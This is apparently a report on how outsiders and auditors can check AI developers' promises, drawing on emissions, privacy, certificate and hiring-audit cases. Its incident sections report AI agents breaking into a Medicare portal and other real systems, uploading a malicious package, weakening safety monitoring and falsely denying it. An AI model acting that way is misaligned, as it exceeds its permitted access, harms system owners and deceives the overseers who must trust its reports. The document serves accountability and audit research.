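In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how ChatGPT treats teenagers. Its researchers registered accounts as 13-year-olds and also ran a larger test, in which they judged 53% of 1,200 responses to 60 prompts to be harmful. That is a serious result for a product teenagers use, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT applied different limits to them. Testing that would require sending the same prompts from adult accounts. The 1,200 responses also provide less information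 than their number suggests, because they came from only 60 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested limits that apply to all users. They sent official and resold models 100 harmful requests, disguised in several published ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With one type of disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged 0.90 through Google but only about 0.67 through the resellers, so someone who tested Google's model through a reseller would have thought it safer than it was.

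The resellers also complicate tests of country limits. OpenAI doesn't offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, and a test account there might confirm that the block works. But people there can still buy access from resellers, who are breaking OpenAI's terms. These sales are not a breach by OpenAI unless it promised to keep such users out by every route or knowingly let a reseller continue.

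### Account bans and protection for researchers

Testers usually break a service's terms when they give a false age or country, and may break them when they deliberately send harmful requests. The company can close their accounts, which ends the test and may cut off access they need for other work. But if the company has promised to remove users who repeatedly ask for forbidden help, a ban is evidence that it keeps that promise, so researchers should record the date and stated reason for each ban instead of leaving those accounts out of the results.

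Researchers who ask for permission avoid the ban, but the company then knows which accounts to treat carefully. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers commit not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. The second commitment is difficult because a researcher and a criminal may send identical prompts. The paper therefore suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, and that companies should offer a fair appeal against suspensions. If the third party kept the list of vetted researchers, a company could also protect testers without learning which accounts to watch.

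Such commitments would be voluntary. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of research from the law against bypassing technical controls. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came largely from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from that law. An exemption would therefore have done little to help a tester whose account had been closed.

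### Limits on military use

A test account cannot show how an army uses a model. A member of the public can ask Claude to choose a bombing target and record its refusal, but a government customer may have different terms, different instructions to the model and a separate installation on a closed network. The public test would give the same result whether or not that customer kept to its limits.

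The war with Iran that began in February 2026 showed that the developer may not know either. The US military used Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude at the time, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek in November 2026, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

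Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. His first statement describes how the system is supposed to work. Confirming that it worked that way during the strike would require records he apparently lacked. His not knowing could have innocent explanations. A customer that runs a model on its own secure systems may not send usage records to the developer, and a chief executive may not know everything that staff with security clearances know.

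Anthropic can state what its contract forbids and how it trained the model, and it can refuse to renew the contract. But it can't vouch for what the customer did with the model unless the customer provides evidence. That evidence would include the text sent to the model, its replies, and a record of what the operators saw and approved before each strike. A military investigator could examine these without publishing them, but the public would then have to trust the investigator.

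### Agents on other people's systems

When an agent enters someone else's computer, the owner may hold part of the evidence without realising it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct one such case. An OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

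| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
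| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security weakness |
| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know |
| 24 September | The press reports the government's announcement |

OpenAI told the agency about the event 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after recording it. Part of the delay before OpenAI recorded the event has an innocent explanation, since the company was looking back through billions of agent runs. The later delay is harder to excuse, though OpenAI may have spent some of it working out what the agent had done. The government took another nine days to tell its own senior officials. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that the incident might also have affected three other government systems.

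OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. The agency could check this against its own logs, if it still had them. An organisation that deletes logs after 60 days would have had to rely on OpenAI's account. Outsiders also could not have predicted the incident by testing ChatGPT, because the agent was internal and lacked the public models' usual safeguards.

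The Medicare case was one of many. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

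The configuration mistake partly excuses the models, but Anthropic still concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The owners of the affected systems could confirm what the models did there, but not the finding about concealment, which depends on the models' full working records.

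Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins during tests. The number of incidents a company publishes is a poor measure of how its agents compare with others, because it depends on how many agents the company runs, how hard it searches its records and how much it discloses. OpenAI found the Medicare case only by searching old runs, so a company that never searched could truthfully say it knew of no incidents. Laws requiring companies to report serious incidents don't solve this problem, because a company can report only what it has found.

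Some misbehaviour has no outside victim who could notice it. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. All the evidence was on OpenAI's own systems, and the public knows about the cases only because the company chose to describe them.

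## Lessons from audits in other industries

Regulators and researchers in other industries have long had to check companies' claims about systems they couldn't observe in operation. Outside checks have exposed false claims or missed serious problems in diesel cars, online advertising, website security and hiring software. A randomised trial in India also measured how much auditors' findings depend on who hires and pays them.

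### Volkswagen on the road

American regulators certified cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them over five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the laboratory test.

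| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the legal limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, except in the hills (about 10 times) |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as on the rollers. Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for engine faults and found none. Cold engines pollute more, but the road tests began with warm ones. Car A emitted up to 90% more while its exhaust filter was cleaning itself, far too little to explain the difference. Car C mostly stayed within the limit on the same kinds of road with the same equipment, so it served as a control.

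The team didn't name any manufacturer and limited its conclusions to the three cars. High readings on the road didn't by themselves prove a violation, since the limit applied to the laboratory test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected the laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens and reported that the EPA credited the study with raising the question. The study was also cheap, with a project award of about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

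A chatbot tester can copy this design by sending the same requests twice, once in the style of a well-known benchmark and once inside ordinary-looking conversations. Both tests are necessary because if the engineers had tested only on the road, Volkswagen could have blamed the high emissions on hills and traffic.

### Google's promise to Safari users

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later. Apple's Safari browser blocked most advertising companies' cookies by default, and Google told Safari users that this setting had the same effect as opting out of its advertising cookie. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, found that Google's code submitted an invisible form, which Safari treated as the user's own action, so Safari accepted the cookie. Mayer needed no access to Google's systems, because the evidence was in the browser. Inside Privacy's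 *FTC Approves $22.5 Million Consent Decree to Settle Charges That Google Bypassed* traces the public scrutiny to a *Wall Street Journal* article of February 2012.

Google replied that it used the form to provide features for signed-in users and had not expected the advertising cookies to follow. That may be true, in which case the evasion was not deliberate. But the statement to Safari users was still wrong, and American law on deceptive statements doesn't require proof of intent.

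The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, obtained a $22.5 million penalty. The FTC's *Milking cookies* (2012) explains that the penalty depended on an earlier case. In 2011 the FTC had accused Google of breaking a promise to Gmail users when it launched Buzz, a social network, and Google had settled by accepting an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. The FTC could compare Google's behaviour with its public promise, but it could seek a fine only because of the earlier order.

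A federal court approved the settlement with Google on 16 November 2012, which the FTC (2012) called "a clear victory for consumers". But Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented, and Out-Law, a legal news service, quoted a privacy lawyer who couldn't see how Google had avoided accepting responsibility. Google had to pay a fine equal to about five hours of its 2011 revenue and disable the cookies.

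False statements by AI developers could come under the same law. In the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), several agencies, including the FTC, said that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. Some local regulators don't need an earlier order to seek civil penalties. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the city's consumer agency can sue for them over deceptive practices. The city's law covers consumer goods and services, so it might protect a chatbot's subscribers but not a publisher who relied on a promise about crawlers.

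Enforcing promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to use vague wording like OpenAI's "may not apply". If the public wants a rule that companies don't want to promise to follow, someone else has to write it.

### DigiNotar's clean audits

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real google.com. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified it against a European standard for such companies. An intruder entered its web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached its secure network on 1 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. The intruder issued 531 fraudulent certificates, and iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reported that the attack may have compromised up to 300,000 Iranian users. *Analysis of ‘Operation Black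 Tulip’*, by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes two months of eavesdropping with false certificates for hundreds of sites, including Google and Skype.

The auditors could have missed this without being dishonest or careless. The intrusion lasted about ten weeks, so an auditor who visited on one random day a year would have had only a one in five chance of being there during it.

The weaknesses that helped the intruder may have been there much longer, and whether an auditor would find them depends on what the audit covers. CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach, Fox-IT details extent of compromise* quotes the investigators' finding that DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments but had not strictly enforced the separation, and that its firewall had many exceptions. An auditor who checked the network diagram would have seen a well-divided network, while one who tried to reach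 the certificate servers from an office computer might have discovered the exceptions.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and began revoking the false certificates. According to its parent company, Vasco, an outside security firm then concluded that DigiNotar had revoked them all. They had missed at least one, for Google, which came to light in late August after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. The investigation that followed was on a different scale from an annual audit. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, gave first findings in 13 pages, and Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, needed 101 pages and almost another year. By then browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates and the company had gone into liquidation. (Browser makers later began requiring certificate authorities to record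 certificates in public logs.)

"Independently audited" therefore means little unless the company also states which systems the auditor examined, how and when. An AI developer could truthfully use the phrase after an audit of one model's training data, even if it had since replaced that model and nobody had examined its crawlers.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

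impact ratio = (share of the group that the tool selects) / (share of the most-selected group that it selects)

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students to search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the employers without an audit report may not have needed one, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight in a decision needs an audit, but one that gives the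 same tool's score 30% and an interview 40% does not. Only the employer knows the weights, and of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have put its audit where nobody could find it. The study does establish that the public can't find out whether most employers broke the law, which is a serious failure for a law that relies on publication.

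The published audits may also be the more favorable ones. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market had ratios below that. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. These employers had a financial reason to do so, because the law's penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, while a low ratio could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

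For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits of hiring tools in New York City. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Many applicants had not given their sex or race, which can change the result. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, the true ratio is (42/120)/0.50 = 0.70.

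New York State's comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test complaints to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes a caller who was told to complain to the employer.

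The agency answered that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But few complaints reach the agency, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so it would see little evidence either way. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. That may change now that the agency has, according to WilmerHale, a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division. A commissioner with subpoena power could demand records showing how much weight an employer gives to a score.

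The EU's requirement to publish training-data summaries avoids part of this problem because it takes effect when a developer releases a general-purpose model, and outsiders can usually see a release. This let the AI Accountability Lab identify models whose summaries seemed to be missing.

### Who pays the auditor

In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit. The state already required auditors to be certified, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and could revoke their licences for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit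 that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
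4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers recheck some plants under the old system. This table compares the two sets of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution.

| System and type of reading | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
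| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better firms. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though a few very dirty plants strongly influence that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

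Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, often because they said the rule didn't cover them, and the new system did not significantly change that share. This matters for New York because better incentives for auditors can't help when a company never hires one.

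### The parts of a working audit

The same working parts recur in all of these cases, and a weakness in one can undo the others.

| Part | Stronger example | Weaker example |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | A numerical limit on nitrogen oxides | New York's formula with no minimum |
| Choice of samples | Random, unannounced rechecks in Gujarat | Employers in New York may leave out some past data if they disclose it |
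| Appointment and pay | Random assignment and a fixed fee | The plant picks the auditor and bargains over the price |
| Publication | The West Virginia team's full results | Audits on employers' own sites, later overwritten |
| Penalties | Closure or loss of electricity in Gujarat | Fines smaller than the cost of a lawsuit |

A standard has to define what counts as a violation and specify whom it covers. Without that, an auditor can describe a system but has no basis for failing it. The auditor also needs to choose what to examine, since a company that knows which records the auditor will read can tidy only those.

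Random rechecks protect against a dishonest auditor in the same way. If an auditor invents ten readings and each independently has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A higher fee alone wouldn't provide this protection, because a plant could still bribe the auditor. And if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business.

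How much publication matters depends on who can act on the results. Gujarat's audits went to a regulator that could shut down plants, and pollution fell without any public list of offenders. The West Virginia engineers couldn't punish anyone, so their findings had an effect only because regulators learned of them and followed up.

### Products that keep changing

One objection is that these methods suit products that stay the same and have agreed measures. A diesel car model emits about the same amount from month to month, and engineers agree on how to measure nitrogen oxides. A chatbot may change without notice and gives different answers to the same question. Its developer may also make promises, such as respecting robots.txt "where appropriate", that two auditors could reasonably judge differently.

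The older cases were less settled than the objection suggests. Car B's emissions ranged from 5 to 20 times the limit depending on the route, and pollution from Gujarat's factories varied from day to day. New York had few agreed measures beyond its formula. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audits were worse as a result, so the New York case partly supports the objection.

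The Volkswagen lesson still applies to AI, because testers can compare a system's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use without agreeing on a safe level. Any consistent measure will reveal a difference, provided the tester collects enough answers to average out their variation. The DigiNotar lesson matters more for AI, since unannounced changes like those Chauvin and colleagues tracked can make a report on a model outdated within weeks. The New York lesson about scope applies to any product. The Google lesson applies only to promises precise enough for a regulator to compare with what the company did.

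Part of Gujarat's lesson applies to AI. A regulator could assign auditors to AI developers and pay them from a common fund even without an agreed measure of safety, as long as there are enough qualified auditors. Paying auditors for accuracy is harder, because someone has to repeat the measurement and compare the results. If the developer updated its model between the audit and the recheck, nobody could tell whether a different result came from the first auditor's error or from the update. The developer would have to keep the tested version, with its settings and filters, available for the recheck.

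## Audits of AI developers with inside access

The engineers who rechecked factories in Gujarat could enter the plant and repeat a reading. An auditor of an AI developer needs similar access to the developer's crawl logs, training records, model weights and staff, because many questions that outside tests leave open can't be answered without it.

### What a company's own records add

A publisher that finds GPTBot in its server log has to work out whether the visitor was really OpenAI's crawler, whether it had read the current robots.txt, and what happened to the page afterward. OpenAI's own crawl log could settle the first two questions if it recorded each fetch and the copy of robots.txt the crawler was using. The third would require other records.

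| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl log | Whether the company's crawler fetched a barred page, and under which version of the rules | Fetches by programs that write to a different log |
| Training manifest (a list of the documents in a training run and where each came from) | Whether text from a barred site entered training, including through a bought dataset | Documents whose origin nobody recorded |
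| Weights | Whether the model learned a marked text or a supposedly filtered subject | How the text got there |
| Staff interviews | Exceptions, workarounds and who approves them | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

The manifest matters most for controls like Google-Extended, whose effects never appear in a site's own log.

Inside access also makes sampling more useful, because the auditor isn't limited to newly built test sites. With the crawl log, an auditor can draw 3,000 sites at random from all those that opted out, including newspapers. If the log shows no forbidden fetches from any of them, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of all opted-out sites had one.

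That figure is reliable only if the log is complete, so the auditor has to test for missing visits. One way is to collect 300 visits that publishers recorded from the company's published addresses and look for each in the company's log. If all 300 are there, the log probably misses less than 1% of visits from those addresses. This check would miss an undeclared crawler using other addresses, but the auditor might find it by working backwards from the training data. For example, if a training set has 2 billion documents and the auditor can trace 1.95 billion of them to a logged fetch or a named dataset, the company has to explain where the other 50 million came from.

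### Why Casper and colleagues want more than black-box access

Companies that allow audits have often let auditors do no more than send prompts to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes, and train it further. Outside-the-box access lets them see the code, documentation, training data and results of the company's own tests.

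Their basic argument is that testing a finite number of prompts can prove that a failure exists but can't prove that none does. The result also depends on which prompts the auditor chooses, and a developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with black-box access also can't tell which part of a service produced a response. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have declined or a filter may have blocked its answer. In the second case, anyone who runs the model without the filter can still get the dangerous answer.

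Casper and colleagues use flattery to illustrate the advantage of white-box access. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor limited to prompts can only compare the model's answers, but one with white-box access can also train a small classifier to guess from the model's internal values whether the user is conservative or liberal. If such classifiers fail, the model is probably not using that information. This is stronger evidence than comparing answers, but it isn't conclusive because a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

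*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it tests the system's actual behavior and exposes fewer secrets. This position is compatible with giving auditors inside access, since sending prompts is one way to confirm that the public service runs the weights they studied.

Outside-the-box access is by far the most useful of the three for checking promises about crawlers and training data. An auditor can't learn from a model's weights when a crawler read robots.txt, or learn by prompting the model which supplier sold the company a dataset.

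### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Developers worry that an auditor could leak the model itself or trade secrets about how they trained it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company keeps some safety information from the public because malicious actors could use part of it and because details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. The worry has some basis, since Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies. Crawl records also raise a privacy problem, because a list of pages fetched for chatbot users shows what those users were asking about.

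Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard. A technical safeguard lets auditors run their analyses on the company's servers through an interface that never releases the weights. Auditors can develop their tests on a mock model and dataset, then submit the tests to be run on the real ones. A physical safeguard has auditors work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards come from financial auditing and include confidentiality contracts and penalties for breaking them.

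They also argue that an auditor may be less of a risk than an employee, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is persuasive for an auditor with one client. But an auditor who inspects three rivals in a year will learn things about each that the other two would like to know, and will still remember them when working for the others, even under a confidentiality contract.

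The technical safeguards are less mature than the legal ones. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system in which the developer can't see the auditor's tests and the auditor can't copy the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, they have tried it only on small models that no customer used.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The proposal's contributors include staff of several organisations that evaluate AI models, who stand to gain from more auditing. The cost estimates are very rough.

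| Level | Duration and access | Cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
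| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor checks samples but assumes they are representative and nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3 the auditor can uncover most concealment but assumes the monitoring equipment is sound. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be trying hard to cheat, and the paper compares it to verifying arms control treaties.

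The scheme can be applied to the claim "our crawler skips sites that opt out", though Brundage and colleagues don't discuss crawlers. An AAL-1 auditor might read the crawler's documentation, interview the engineer in charge and run the crawler against 300 test sites. This would expose a crawler that misreads robots.txt, but not one in which someone had switched off the opt-out check for a list of valuable sites.

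An AAL-2 auditor would probably find that list by sampling fetches from the production log and confirming that the crawler in use is the one the company presented. The auditor could still miss a second crawler run by another team, because it would write to a log the auditor never sampled. At AAL-3 the auditor could examine every team's network traffic and trace the training data back to its sources, so the company would have to falsify several sets of records consistently to hide a second crawler. At AAL-4 any changes to the logs would be detectable, and inspectors could arrive without notice.

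Even at AAL-4, the result would not cover a contractor's crawler or a purchased copy of the same pages.

A related mistake, which the paper calls an abstraction error, is to treat a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. For example, an auditor might examine the best-behaved of a company's crawlers, or examine the right one a week before an engineer changes its settings. Because of such changes, the paper recommends that every finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds.

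Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They designed the audits around four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. These don't include crawling or training on opted-out text, so a company could pass an audit at a high level without anyone examining its crawler.

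### What reviewers have seen since 2025

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done many of the published reviews that used inside access. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic supplied the draft with and without redactions, then answered questions in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. Both documents changed during the review, and Anthropic said the work had helped speed up some changes in its practices. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. The review was narrower than an independent investigation because METR checked an argument that Anthropic had written.

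Two more reviews followed in the first half of 2026. METR examined an unredacted report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) and Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating its research was low (METR, 2026). For the second review, METR read five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised both reports during the reviews and METR reviewed the revisions, so readers can compare METR's opinions before and after the changes.

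METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the four companies. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR said each company could decide which of its secrets appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the rest. It also said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

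The terms changed again in October 2026, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Akinai (2026), a Japanese journalist, reported that the team had six members, with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement, followed the older terms. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

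The deeper access soon led to a criticism that an outsider reading only the public report would have had little basis to make. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

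Readers can't check much of the evidence, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This protects readers, who at least know how much they are taking on trust. Even with full access, METR still had some doubts, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

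METR relies on donations and has said that AI companies don't pay it for evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic's stated rule is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. It names Accenture, a consultancy, as an evaluator. Accenture announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating.

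Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can also order an outside review. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, noted that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. All of these reviews concerned severe risks from the models, and none tested whether ClaudeBot obeys robots.txt or whether opted-out text reached a training run.

### Scorecards of company commitments

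Several research groups have graded many companies at once, without inside access. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023. They turned each promise into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

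A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. The company may still protect them, because a cautious security team might prefer not to describe its protections. A company can also earn marks by publishing a good description of a practice that its staff ignore. If the same method were applied to crawlers, a developer would earn marks for a clear page about robots.txt whether or not its crawler read the file.

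Other scorecards grade the quality of the promises. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They describe what the policies contained, so a company with a vague policy would score badly even if it followed that policy fully.

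The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has experts give companies letter grades in its *AI Safety Index*. In the summer 2025 edition, no company did better than a C+. The index partly grades behaviour, since it uses some results from tests of the models, but most of its evidence comes from documents and companies' survey answers. Most commitment scorecards share this limit. The Duke team's crawler study is a better example of how to check conduct, because it compared a rule with what each program did.

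### What the rules require in December 2026

The American rules described here concern severe risks from advanced models, and none of them requires anyone to check a promise about crawlers. The EU code also contains commitments on crawling.

| Rule | Claims covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; statements about catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general; no compulsory audit |
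| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; incident reports | A state office and the attorney general; no compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety framework | An independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Safety, security, copyright and crawling | The EU's AI Office, with outside evaluators for some models |
| White House accord | Internal safety controls | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board |

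California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law would not cover a false statement about robots.txt, which concerns neither subject. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, and they may be the state's best source of inside evidence for now.

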